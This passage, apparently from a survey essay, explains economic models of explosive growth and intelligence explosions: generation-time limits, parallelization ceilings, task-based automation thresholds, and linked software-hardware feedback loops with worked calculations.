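Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. In AI, he puts them at decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, months for better pretraining methods, and seconds for better scaffolds, the software around a model that organises its work. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also advance. If generation times stop shrinking and each generation raises technology by a fixed percentage,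 growth speeds up while generations are getting shorter and then settles at a fast exponential rate.

The theorem itself is hard to dispute. One could object that an economy does not move in rounds, since thousands of projects overlap, but a continuous version with a delay has the same property:

dy/dt = g₀ · y(t) · (y(t−τ)/y₀)^ε

During any period of length τ, the growth rate depends only on output in the previous period. Because that output was finite, output is still finite when the current period ends. A literal singularity therefore requires the delay τ to shrink to zero.

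The delay has a smaller practical effect than this suggests. It matters once the growth rate changes a lot within one round, and on the hyperbola the growth rate doubles as the time left falls from 2τ to τ. The formula for T is therefore a reasonable guide until about one generation time before the singularity, although the delayed economy runs somewhat behind schedule throughout. With 10 percent starting growth and ε = 0.5, a one-year delay starts to matter seriously when growth is around 200 percent a year, and a five-year delay when it is around 40 percent. For a loop that runs through chip factories and power stations, Ord's correction could apply before growth becomes extremely fast.

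The threshold also remains at EC = 1. With a fixed generation time and f(A) proportional to A^(1+ε), each round eventually multiplies the logarithm of A by about 1 + ε, so growth keeps accelerating if ε is positive but not if it is negative. Crossing the threshold still changes the kind of growth, but growth above it is now double-exponential.

Ord also concludes that measuring returns over a finite range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether a process has a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves at every level of technology up to infinity. He still treats measured returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion, and thinks people should also track how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall.

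### Limits on parallel research

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to a different assumption, that technology can advance as fast as one likes if enough researchers work on it. The idea production function allows this even when λ is low, though more researchers are then needed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it, because the improvements must be found, installed and tested, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

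Trammell and Korinek write such a limit as

g_A proportional to h(A) · f(K)

where f rises with the capital used in research but never exceeds some maximum, f̄. However much capital research uses, technology cannot grow faster than h(A) · f̄. If h is constant, automated research can raise growth only up to a fixed ceiling. If h rises with A, the ceiling itself rises as technology improves, and the outcome depends on how fast it does so.

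In the Epoch AI article, Trammell describes the limit as a second input, which he calls parallelization technology: everything that allows researchers to divide work, carry it out at the same time and recombine the results. Effective research is then whichever is scarcer, the raw research input R or the parallelization technology P. He distinguishes three cases in words, and a small extension of the idea production function reproduces them:

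g_A = min(R, P)^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose a 1 percent rise in technology, A, eventually raises R by q percent through the feedback loop and P by p percent. The growth rate of technology then varies with A raised to the power λ · min(p, q) − β.

- If p is at least q, parallelization technology keeps up with research input and the usual threshold applies.
- If p is below q but above β/λ, growth still explodes, but more slowly.
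- If p equals β/λ, growth is exponential. Automating research can raise its rate but cannot make it accelerate indefinitely.

The equation has a fourth case too. If p is below β/λ, growth slows down, even if R is growing explosively.

Suppose λ = β = 1 and α = 0.4, research is funded from output, and capital is proportional to output, so that q is 1/0.6, or 1.67. Technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year. Without a parallelization limit, the singularity comes after 75 years. If the limit binds from the start, the singularity comes after 250 years when p = 1.2 and never when p = 1.

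It seems very plausible that some ceiling exists at any given moment. Trammell points to two causes in AI research. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another, learn from one another's results and combine their work. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling substantially, but only once.

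Nobody knows p, the speed at which the ceiling rises. Trammell believes that research input, not parallelization, has usually been the scarcer factor. If so, historical data on research contain little information about the ceiling, and even accurate estimates of r from those data could mislead about what happens when the number of researchers multiplies a thousandfold. He proposes giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time, then checking at what size extra agents stop helping and how far better coordination tools move that point. The results would show how p behaves in one narrow field. For now, his argument supports more uncertainty about timing, and he does not claim that it rules out an explosion.

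A milder version needs no hard ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could do the most easily divided tasks first, leaving each additional researcher with work that is harder to divide. λ would then fall as R rises, and an economy that starts above the threshold could drop below it.

Ord's objection and Trammell's overlap, since a floor on generation time is one reason extra researchers stop helping. But Trammell's ceiling can rise indefinitely as technology improves, and if it rises fast enough, his model still has a singularity. By Ord's theorem, generation time would then have to shrink to zero. Faster chips and robots could shorten it a great deal, but there is no evidence that anything could shorten it without limit.

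### Infinity in a finite world

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes technology will become infinite. They use a hyperbola as others use an exponential curve for the early spread of an infection, as a description that fits until some limit missing from the equation becomes important. The idea production function includes no such limit. β is the same at every level of technology, so diminishing returns slow the loop equally at every stage, and an economy that begins above the threshold stays above it. Trammell and Korinek note that if there are only so many technologies to discover, β must eventually rise without bound and growth in A must stop.

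How much the economy can grow before that point matters more than the date T. The economy that starts at 2 percent growth with ε = 0.1 has to become 580 billion times larger before its growth passes 30 percent a year. It would meet some physical limit long before then, so it would be hard to tell apart from an economy just below the threshold. With ε = 0.5 it has to become 225 times larger, or nine times larger if growth starts at 10 percent, which is much less likely to exhaust the available energy, materials or ideas. People could observe the explosive regime only in an economy that is well above the threshold or already growing fast.

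It also matters which quantity is heading for infinity, because some can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100 percent. An infinite A in a model of computing efficiency would be much stranger, but even then output need not become infinite. Trammell similarly argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that technological progress could speed up by orders of magnitude while official measures of real GDP growth barely changed.

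In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues obtain a singularity within six years. Such a date is best read as an upper limit on how long the model can remain valid, because some constraint that the model omits must take over by then. Growth before the constraint takes over may be modest or enormous, depending on how far away the constraint is, which the equations don't specify.

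## Replacing researchers with machines, task by task

The lab-equipment threshold, r = 1−α, applies when research uses only inputs that can be bought with output. Today, most of a typical research budget pays for people, and perhaps a tenth pays for equipment. AI could change this by automating researchers' tasks, probably some long before others. It would also automate work in factories and offices, which strengthens the feedback loop because more of the economy then runs on machines. The shares of research and production work that machines must do before growth becomes explosive depend on how tasks combine into output.

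### Zeira's task model

The economist Joseph Zeira published the basic model in 1998. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, output comes from a bundle of tasks:

Y = A · X₁^w₁ · X₂^w₂ · X₃^w₃ · ...

Xᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, wᵢ is the weight of that task, and the weights sum to 1. One worker produces one unit of any task. Once engineers work out how to automate a task, one unit of capital can also produce one unit of it, and by assumption firms then find capital cheaper than labor for that task.

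Economists call a bundle of this form Cobb-Douglas. Spending on each task is a constant share of income, equal to its weight wᵢ, whatever the task's price. If the price halves, people buy twice as much of the task. The spending goes to the worker who performs the task or the owner of the machine that does.

1. Let α be the total weight of the automated tasks. Capital spreads over them in proportion to their weights, so automated task i gets a fraction wᵢ/α of it.
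2. Labour spreads over the other tasks in the same way, and each gets a fraction wᵢ/(1−α) of it.
3. When the tasks are multiplied together, the exponents on K add up to α and those on L to 1−α. Apart from a constant, Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

This is the ordinary production function again, with α now interpreted as the weight of the tasks that machines perform. If machines take over a share f of the work that people still do, measured by weight, capital's exponent rises to α + f(1−α) and labour's falls to (1−α)(1−f). With α = 0.4 and f = 0.5, the exponents become 0.7 and 0.3. Output per person grows at g_A divided by labour's exponent, so if technology grows 1 percent a year, output per person now grows 3.3 percent a year, up from 1.7 percent. Growth rises even though technology improves no faster, because more of the work is done by capital, which can be accumulated from output.

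The model fits history badly, because machines have been taking over tasks since the industrial revolution, which should have raised both growth and capital's share of income. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues discuss an explanation by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who suggest that people may invent new tasks for workers about as fast as they automate old ones. Spending may also shift away from automated tasks as they become cheap, which happens when tasks substitute for one another less easily than the Cobb-Douglas form assumes. So f has to stand for the net change in weight, which a count of automated tasks would overstate.

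### The condition with machines in both sectors

Research is also a bundle of tasks. Earlier, research input was K_R^γ · L_R^(1−γ), with γ the capital share, and the loop strength was rγ/(1−α). Now let machines take over a share f_A of the human work in research and a share f_Y of the human work in goods production. Replacing the old exponents with the new ones gives

EC = r · [γ + f_A(1−γ)] / [(1−α)(1−f_Y)]

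Growth is explosive when EC exceeds 1. At λ = 1, r equals 1/β, and the condition becomes

γ + f_A(1−γ) > β(1−α)(1−f_Y)

The left side is the weight of machines in research. On the right, (1−α)(1−f_Y) is the weight of people in goods production. It is multiplied by β, so the requirement is higher when research gets harder more quickly. When λ is below 1, β/λ replaces β.

Erdil and Besiroglu use r = 0.32 for the US economy, from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At λ = 1, β is about 3.1, and with a labour share of 0.6, β(1−α) is 1.86. If we ignore the small amount of capital that research already uses (γ = 0), the condition is f_A > 1.86 · (1−f_Y).

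If AI takes over all research and goods production stays as it is, the left side reaches its maximum of 1, still below 1.86. This is the lab-equipment economy again, with steady growth of a little over 2 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent. For growth to explode, machines must also take over 46 percent of the human work in goods production, because 1 − 1/1.86 is 0.46. If automation advances equally in both sectors, the automated share of each must reach 1.86/2.86, or 65 percent. Starting from γ = 0.1 lowers this only to 64 percent.

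| Human research work automated | Human goods work automated | Loop strength (EC) | Steady output growth if population grows by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.54 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.54 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 25% | 0.72 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.81 | 7.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.08 | none |
| 70% | 70% | 1.25 | none |

At these values, automating goods production matters more than automating research. Each percentage point of automation in goods production lowers the required automation of research by 1.86 points. Automating half of both sectors produces as strong a loop as automating all research and no goods production. If β(1−α) is below 1, or equivalently if r is above 0.6, automating research matters more, and fully automating it is enough by itself for explosive growth.

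If research and goods production are automated equally, the share of labor's tasks that must be automated for explosive growth is not very sensitive to β, rising from 47 percent at β = 1.5 to 75 percent at β = 5. If machines do all the research, the share required in goods production is much more sensitive. It is zero at β = 1.5, 17 percent at β = 2, and 67 percent at β = 5. A forecaster who expects AI to automate research first therefore needs a much better estimate of β than one who expects automation to spread evenly.

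National accounts would show the approach to the threshold. At 65 percent automation, labour's share of income in goods production would have fallen from 60 percent to 21 percent. Workers could still earn more than they do today, because output would be much larger. Laboratories would also shift most of their spending to machines. In this model, an economy whose labour share stays near 60 percent would be far from the threshold, even if AI systems perform many tasks.

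### When machines do everything

At f_Y = 1, people have no weight left in goods production, and the right side of the condition is zero. Output is then proportional to capital, Y = A · K. Each machine helps to build more machines, with no shortage of workers to slow the process down, and output grows at

g_Y = g_A + s · A − δ

with s the investment share and δ the depreciation rate, as before. This is the first of the examples that Aghion and colleagues use to study singularities. If A is constant, growth is steady. If A rises at a constant rate, growth is double-exponential. They call this a Type I growth explosion, as opposed to a Type II explosion, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

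A Type I explosion can be slow. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a third of a unit of output in the first year of full automation, the economy invests a quarter of its output, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and technology improves by 1 percent a year. Growth then starts at about 4 percent a year and reaches 13 percent after 70 years and 30 percent after about 140.

Human researchers are enough for this kind of acceleration. Even if their number is constant, technology keeps improving, though by a smaller percentage each year, and the growth rate of output rises with it. Once research uses any capital at all, the result is stronger. With ξ the exponent on capital in research and depreciation left out, the two equations are

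dA/dt = c · K^ξ · A^(1−β)

dK/dt = s · A · K

Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives K^ξ proportional to A^(β+1), apart from a constant that stops mattering as A grows. Substituting this back into the first equation gives

dA/dt ≈ (ξ · s/(β+1)) · A²

This is hyperbolic growth whatever the value of β, because capital accumulates fast enough to compensate however quickly research gets harder. β and ξ still affect the timing. With β = 3.1, an economy on this path that is already growing at 30 percent a year reaches its singularity after about 17 years if machines do all the research (ξ = 1), and after about 140 years if ξ is 0.1.

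The result holds even if some human tasks remain. If people keep 5 percent of their present work in goods production, the right side of the condition is 0.093, and a capital share of a tenth in research, roughly today's, would be just enough to meet it. In this limit, growth can become explosive without any AI researchers, though an economy that has automated almost all goods production has probably automated much of its research too.

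Aghion and colleagues also consider the opposite case, in which machines do all the research and only people make goods. Their equations are dA/dt = K · A^φ, where φ is 1−β, and Y = A · L. They prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is positive, which means that β is below 1. The task condition also requires β < 1 here, because goods production uses no capital and α is therefore 0. When capital has a weight of 0.4 in goods production, the condition loosens to β < 1.67. The β value of 3.1 is far above both limits, so the common claim that automating research leads to a singularity would hold only if β were much lower or a good deal of work elsewhere were also automated.

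AI might lower β. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is that each new generation of researchers has to learn more before reaching the frontier. An AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person might escape this burden. The other is that the easiest discoveries come first, which they compare to fishing out a pond. Better researchers would not make the remaining discoveries more plentiful. If β reflects mostly the learning burden, estimates from human research overstate how hard research will be for machines. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

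Their appendix adds a version of the argument that faster innovation can eliminate inventors' profits. In this version, each innovation takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. The faster machines complete the first step, the less anyone earns by paying people to complete the second, and in the extreme case innovation tapers off. The task condition leaves out incentives because it assumes that the economy spends a constant share of its resources on research regardless of the reward.

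### Increasing returns, and what output cannot buy

Erdil and Besiroglu reach the threshold from a different starting point. They write output as Y = A · K^d, where K now covers every physical input that investment can expand, including AI workers, and d measures the returns to these inputs together. Growth is hyperbolic if

r + d > 1

With r at 0.32, d must exceed 0.68. This is equivalent to the 46 percent requirement, because capital already has a weight of 0.4 and adding 46 percent of labour's 0.6 brings it to 0.68.

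They then argue that d would be close to 1 if AI could substitute for human labour generally. Investment could then add workers as well as machines, and doubling both doubles output even without better technology. A value of d as low as 0.68 would mean that doubling every input raises output by only 60 percent, and they cite estimates of returns to scale in existing economies well above that. They rate the argument as relatively strong, though they give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more for growth than the number of people producing ideas.

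The most serious objection is that copying an economy takes more than machines and workers; it also takes inputs such as land. The estimates of returns to scale come from economies in which land and energy have seldom been the main limit, so they may not apply to an economy a hundred times larger. In the model, even when machines do all the research, growth stays steady if the inputs that output cannot buy have a combined weight of more than 0.32.

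Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that a new bottleneck could prevent explosive growth. They note that growth rates have risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and that one new bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives about a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth accelerates by a further order of magnitude. Their own estimate is well below that, partly because measured returns to scale are well above the 0.68 threshold, and partly because adding AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if the objection is right. They find the evidence on specific bottlenecks more ambiguous. Built-up land covers about 1.5 percent of the habitable surface, and the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. If output could grow a hundredfold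 before land limited it, growth of 30 percent a year could continue for about 18 years. Until such a limit is reached, the input behaves as if investment could expand it, so it would shorten an explosion without preventing one. The 40 percent figure rests on a single past bottleneck, however, so it deserves little weight either way.

The economist Matt Clancy makes a better case for a large fixed weight in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a written debate with Besiroglu. He accepts that no single obstacle is likely to be decisive, but expects many small ones to add up. Crops and clinical trials take time. Some jobs produce no data that a machine could learn from, regulators reserve others for licensed people, and audiences pay to see human performers. A weight of 0.32 would be high for any one of these obstacles, but not obviously for all of them together. Besiroglu replies that researchers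 could run many experiments in parallel and design them better, and that the profits from automation would push governments to relax rules. Clancy considers these replies speculative.

Clancy also points to history. Machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. The displaced workers moved to other tasks, the incentive to automate kept rising, and growth in the United States stayed close to 2 percent a year. Besiroglu answers that past technologies automated small segments of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas AI that could do anything a person can would automate many tasks at once. He agrees that explosive growth probably requires automation to be complete or accelerating. Assuming AI that can do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the probability of growth at least ten times the past century's rate for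 a decade or more at 65 percent. Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

History is much better evidence about partial automation than about an economy in which machines do everything, because no such economy has existed. The thresholds of 46 and 65 percent are based on the assumption that when machines take over a task, its weight moves permanently from labour to capital. A century of automation moved very little weight in total, so for the thresholds to apply, AI would have to differ from earlier machines in that respect as well as in the number of tasks it can perform.

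### If research spreads over more products

All these thresholds depend on the semi-endogenous theory. In the main rival family of models, a larger population develops proportionally more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* introduced the first of these models, in which extra research effort can go into a greater variety of solutions to similar problems.

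In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell asks what automation would do if such models were right. These models separate vertical innovation, which makes production of an existing product more efficient, from horizontal innovation, which adds a new product. Trammell thinks that writers on AI, himself included, have relied too heavily on the semi-endogenous theory, partly because Jones, its main proponent, happens to have long been interested in AI as well.

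Evidence that research gets harder within individual products may not apply to the economy as a whole. Trammell cites a 2025 reply by Philippe Aghion and others, which suggests that entrepreneurs may work on a product until it becomes too hard to improve, then replace it with a new one that has room for improvement. Every product line would then show diminishing returns even if the whole economy faced none. Trammell's best guess is still that harder research explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher.

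He also found a strange implication of these models that their builders had apparently missed. If a fixed number of researchers concentrated on half as many products, each product would improve twice as fast. Suppose the range of products shrinks in proportion to the square of the time remaining until some date T. If vertical innovation starts at a rate g₀, the efficiency of each remaining product at time t has risen by a factor of

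exp[g₀ · T · t/(T − t)]

In these models, larger quantities of the old products can make up for lost variety. If the loss follows a power of the number of products, as in the standard formulation, the exponential gain eventually outweighs it, and output becomes infinite at T, however early T is. Infinite output requires a continuous range of products and researchers who can switch between them instantly. Even with realistic frictions, though, narrowing the range would be enormously valuable, and any country or large firm could have done it. Later versions, by the economist Pietro Peretto and others, avoid the exact proportionality that Jones criticised, but Trammell thinks they make this problem worse.

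Young's original model escapes the problem because returns to research on any one product diminish extremely quickly. Progress there rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Trammell considers an extreme version, in which no number of researchers can improve a product faster than some maximum rate g. If so, the task condition fails, because automating research cannot raise the growth of technology above g. With the range of products held fixed, long-run output growth is at most

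g/[(1−α)(1−f_Y)] + n

where n is population growth. If g and n are both 1 percent, this ceiling is 2.7 percent today, 4.3 percent once machines do half of the human work in goods production, and 18 percent once they do nine tenths of it. Steady growth above 30 percent a year requires about 94 percent. Growth accelerates without limit only when machines do all of it, and Trammell then expects output to grow at best double-exponentially, as robots build robots at an ever faster rate. This is the Type I explosion again, with no singularity at a finite date. He finds a limit of this kind fairly believable, for much the same reason that he expects a ceiling on parallel research.

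Accepting the strange implication instead would mean that economic growth has always been hugely inefficient, because each entrepreneur needs a separate patent or trade secret and so reinvents what others have already made. AI researchers that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than past human researchers and could not build anything. The threshold would then depend on coordination, and neither f_A nor f_Y would matter much. Trammell finds this much less plausible, because it requires every government, firm and philanthropist to have overlooked an almost unlimited gain for as long as organised research has existed.

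## Software, chips and general research as linked loops

The task model has one technology, A, and one β for all research. This fits AI badly because how much work AI systems can do depends on chips and on the software that runs on them, which improve at different speeds. Most research, such as work on drugs, crops or materials, improves neither directly. Davidson and colleagues, in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, give each research field its own β and let progress in one field speed up research in another. They call the result an innovation network, and it can grow explosively even when no single field could do so alone.

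### Two fields that help each other

Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of computing hardware. The number of researchers in each field is constant. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips, so the growth rates are

g_S = c_S · H^p_S · S^(−β_S)

g_H = c_H · S^p_H · H^(−β_H)

where c_S and c_H are constants. The exponent p_S is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up software research, and p_H is the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up hardware research. Economists call these effects spillovers. The threshold takes three steps.

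1. If hardware improves by 1 percent, software research speeds up by p_S percent. The gain in software accumulates until diminishing returns cancel the speed-up, which happens once software is p_S/β_S percent better than it would have been.
2. By the same reasoning, a 1 percent improvement in software eventually makes hardware p_H/β_H percent better.
3. One pass around the loop therefore turns a 1 percent improvement in hardware into a further improvement of (p_S · p_H)/(β_S · β_H) percent.

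Growth is explosive when that figure is above 1, or equivalently when

p_S · p_H > β_S · β_H

The equations have the same form as Example 3 in Aghion and colleagues, except that a second technology replaces capital and there is no depreciation, so the earlier proof of a finite-time singularity applies here too.

Suppose β_S is 1 and β_H is 0.2. Neither field can sustain its own growth with a constant number of researchers. Together, they grow explosively if the product of their spillovers exceeds the product of their β values. That product is 0.2 here, so spillovers of 0.45 in each direction are enough. If β_H were also 1, the product of the spillovers would have to exceed 1. Two fields that help each other can therefore grow explosively even if one has steep diminishing returns, provided ideas get harder to find only slowly in the other.

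### The general rule

With many fields, the loops overlap, and multiplying spillovers around each one separately no longer gives the answer. It helps to put all the effects in a table. With the same β values and spillovers of 0.5 in each direction, the table for software and hardware is:

| | Software improves by 1% | Hardware improves by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly software progress, dS/dt | 0% | +0.5% |
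| Change in yearly hardware progress, dH/dt | +0.5% | +0.8% |

Each diagonal entry is 1−β for its field, because the idea production function makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β). The other entries are the spillovers between fields.

Suppose hardware improves by 1 percent and software by 0.48 percent. Yearly software progress then rises by 0.5 percent, and yearly hardware progress rises by 0.24 + 0.8 = 1.04 percent. In both fields, the percentage rise in yearly progress is 1.04 times the percentage rise in the technology itself, so both growth rates go up, and they will go up again with the next improvement.

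The number 1.04 is an eigenvalue of the table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a table of this kind, which mathematicians call a matrix, scales up a mix of changes without altering their proportions. In the general model, M_ij is the percentage change in yearly progress in field i when technology j improves by 1 percent. The rule that Davidson and colleagues derive is that growth is explosive when

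the largest eigenvalue of M > 1

If the table has a single entry, 1−β, that entry exceeds 1 only if β is negative, meaning that research gets easier as knowledge advances. For two fields, the rule reduces to the product condition above. "Largest" takes the sign into account, so a field with a β of 3, whose own entry is −2, damps growth.

Under this rule, a new spillover can lower the largest eigenvalue only if the spillover is harmful. A model that leaves out real links between fields therefore makes an explosion look harder to reach than it is.

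The rule does not determine when the singularity would occur. In the example above, if hardware initially grows at 20 percent a year and software at about 9 percent, the singularity is about 150 years away. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also caution in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article about the model, that output may take many decades to diverge when the economy is close to the threshold.

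### Making AI labour out of chips and software

So far the researchers have been people. To let AI do research, the model needs a measure of how much work AI systems can perform. Call it Z, for AI labour:

Z = Q · S

Q is the economy's total computing capacity, and S is the amount of work software does with each unit of that capacity. Doubling the number of chips can double the number of AI workers, and so can software that needs half as much computing for the same work.

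People buy computing capacity out of output. If they spend a constant share s of output on chips, and H is the capacity that one unit of output buys, then dQ/dt = s · H · Y − δ · Q. The rest of the economy follows the task model. AI labour performs a share f_Y of the human work in goods production, and shares f_S, f_H and f_A of the human work in software research, hardware research and general research. Goods production is then

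Y = A · K^α · (Z^f_Y · L^(1−f_Y))^(1−α)

and research input in field i is Z^f_i · L^(1−f_i). In a simplified version with a constant workforce and no conventional equipment in research, four steps lead to the threshold.

1. Computing capacity grows at g_Y + g_H, since a richer economy buys more chips and each purchase brings more capacity. AI labour therefore grows at g_Z = g_Y + g_H + g_S.
2. Each technology grows at its returns to research times the growth of its research input. That gives g_S = r_S · f_S · g_Z, g_H = r_H · f_H · g_Z and g_A = r_A · f_A · g_Z.
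3. Once conventional capital has caught up with output, the production function gives g_Y = f_Y · g_Z + g_A/(1−α).
4. Substituting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives

g_Z = [f_Y + f_S · r_S + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α)] · g_Z

The term in brackets is the explosion-condition value, EC, the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in AI labour eventually raises AI labour again. If EC is below 1, the equation holds only when g_Z is zero, so growth fades unless the workforce grows. If EC is above 1, every increase in AI labour leads to a larger one.

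Each term in the bracket represents one way AI labour feeds back into producing more AI labour. The strengths in the table below assume machines do 10 percent of the human work in every sector, with illustrative returns of r_S = 0.8, r_H = 5 and r_A = 0.32, and α = 0.4.

| Term | Route | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| f_Y | AI labour makes goods, and the extra output buys chips | 0.10 |
| f_S · r_S | AI labour improves software, so each chip does more work | 0.08 |
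| f_H · r_H | AI labour improves chip designs, so each purchase brings more computing | 0.50 |
| f_A · r_A/(1−α) | AI labour improves general technology, and the extra output buys chips | 0.05 |

These add up to 0.73, so growth is steady. If population grows by 1 percent a year, AI labour grows by about 25 percent a year and output by about 5 percent, compared with 1.5 percent without automation. At these values, the threshold is a little under 14 percent automation in every sector, close to the 13 percent that Davidson and colleagues get from their calibration. Both are far below the 65 percent threshold in the single-technology model. Nearly all the difference comes from the hardware term, which rests on the belief that hardware research has had very high returns.

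The strengths are summed because every route passes through AI labour. A 1 percent rise in Z sets off all four processes at once, and their effects on Z add together. In terms of the general rule, the largest eigenvalue is above 1 exactly when the sum of the strengths is above 1.

If the software and hardware terms are zero, the condition becomes f_Y + f_A · r_A/(1−α) > 1, which is equivalent to the task condition from the single-technology model with no conventional equipment in research. The two formulas reach 1 at the same point and imply the same growth rate, but their values differ away from the threshold. When machines do half of the work in goods production and in research, the earlier formula gives 0.54 and the sum gives 0.77, because the earlier formula puts goods automation in the denominator, while the sum counts it as a separate loop.

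### Why only general research has the labour share beneath it

r_A is divided by 1−α, while r_S and r_H are not, because general technology reaches AI labour through output. As in the lab-equipment model, a 1 percent improvement in A raises output by 1/(1−α) percent once capital has caught up, or 1.67 percent when α is 0.4. The economy can therefore buy 1.67 percent more chips.

A 1 percent improvement in software raises AI labour by 1 percent with no new machines. A 1 percent improvement in hardware does the same once the economy has replaced its old chips, which requires no increase in spending. In both cases nothing else has to build up before the improvement takes full effect.

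The f_Y term also has no 1−α in its denominator, even though it passes through output and conventional capital. AI labour has an exponent of f_Y · (1−α) in the production function, so a 1 percent rise in AI labour first raises output by f_Y · (1−α) percent. Capital accumulation then multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), which cancels the labour share, 1−α, and leaves f_Y percent.

Part of the asymmetry comes from units. As TFP, A multiplies both capital and labour. If economists measured technology by how much it multiplies labour only, the same discoveries would give estimated returns 1/(1−α) times as large, and no division by 1−α would be needed. S and H are already in equivalent units, since they measure how much AI labour a given expenditure provides. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to check which measure an estimate is based on. An r of 0.32 from TFP data contributes 0.53 at full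 automation, while an r of 0.32 for software would contribute 0.32.

### Software improving itself on fixed hardware

In the shortest loop, nobody builds any chips and output does not matter. Suppose computing capacity stays at Q and machines do all software research, so that research input is simply Q · S. Toby Ord makes this substitution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Putting it into the idea production function gives

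dS/dt = (Q · S)^λ · S^(1−β) = Q^λ · S^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates when the exponent on S is above 1, which happens when λ > β, or equivalently r_S > 1. If people still do part of the research, the exponent becomes 1 + λ · f_S − β and the condition becomes f_S · r_S > 1. Both are the four-term condition with the other three terms set to zero.

Doubling the quality of software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Doubling research input yields r_S doublings of software quality. If r_S is above 1, each doubling of software quality therefore leads to more than one further doubling.

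Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, r_S is 1.25 and each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a little under four years in total. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, r_S is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes more than two years.

Q appears in the equation only as a multiplier. Doubling a laboratory's chips speeds up its software progress by a factor of 2^λ but does not change which side of the threshold it is on. The same holds for the jump in research effort when AI first replaces human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a longer report, predicts that soon after full automation, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.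 Progress would then be much faster than today whatever the value of r_S, but r_S would still determine whether it kept accelerating.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In this model, no explosion would follow if r_S were below 1, because progress would slow down even though each generation of machines would still improve on the last.

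The equation treats better software only as a way of running more workers of the same quality. Ord points out that this makes it a model of exploding labour, and that the model gives something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, allow for quality by replacing f_S with two factors:

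(return to research) · (effect of capability on research effort) · (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage rise in one quantity when the other rises by 1 percent. The last two factors multiply to f_S if doubling software efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of AI workers. Based on the estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect, the product of these two factors is between 1 and 2 times the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. So doubling software efficiency might be worth up to two doublings of AI workers, which would lower the r_S required for an explosion. But the range is shaky because it combines separate studies that used different tasks and older models.

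Forethought sees two main obstacles to a software explosion. Software research needs computing for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, and here the number of chips is fixed. Training a new model can also take months. However, Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could shorten both experiments and training runs.

### Software and the wider economy

If software falls short of the threshold by itself, it still makes it easier for the rest of the economy to reach it. Rearranging the four-term condition gives

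[f_Y + f_H · r_H + f_A · r_A/(1−α)] / (1 − f_S · r_S) > 1

When machines do all software research and r_S is 0.8, the denominator is 0.2, so software multiplies the strength of every other loop by five. The other three terms then need to add up to only 0.2. With the illustrative returns used above, automating a little over 3 percent of the human work in goods production, hardware research and general research would bring them to that total.

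Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes the same addition in plain terms, based on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. It distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop in which AI and robots build more of them. The r values of the active loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. The production loop corresponds to f_Y in the four-term condition, at least for the industries that make chips. If robots do all the work of building robots and chip factories, that loop has an r value of exactly 1, and any improvement in technology takes the total above 1.

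Forethought also points out that the strengths of the loops are not independent. If extra computing does little to make AI more capable, both chip loops are weak. If extra intelligence does little for research because something else limits laboratories' progress, all the loops are weak. Because the loops are likely to be strong or weak together, adding up middling guesses for each gives a misleadingly confident total.

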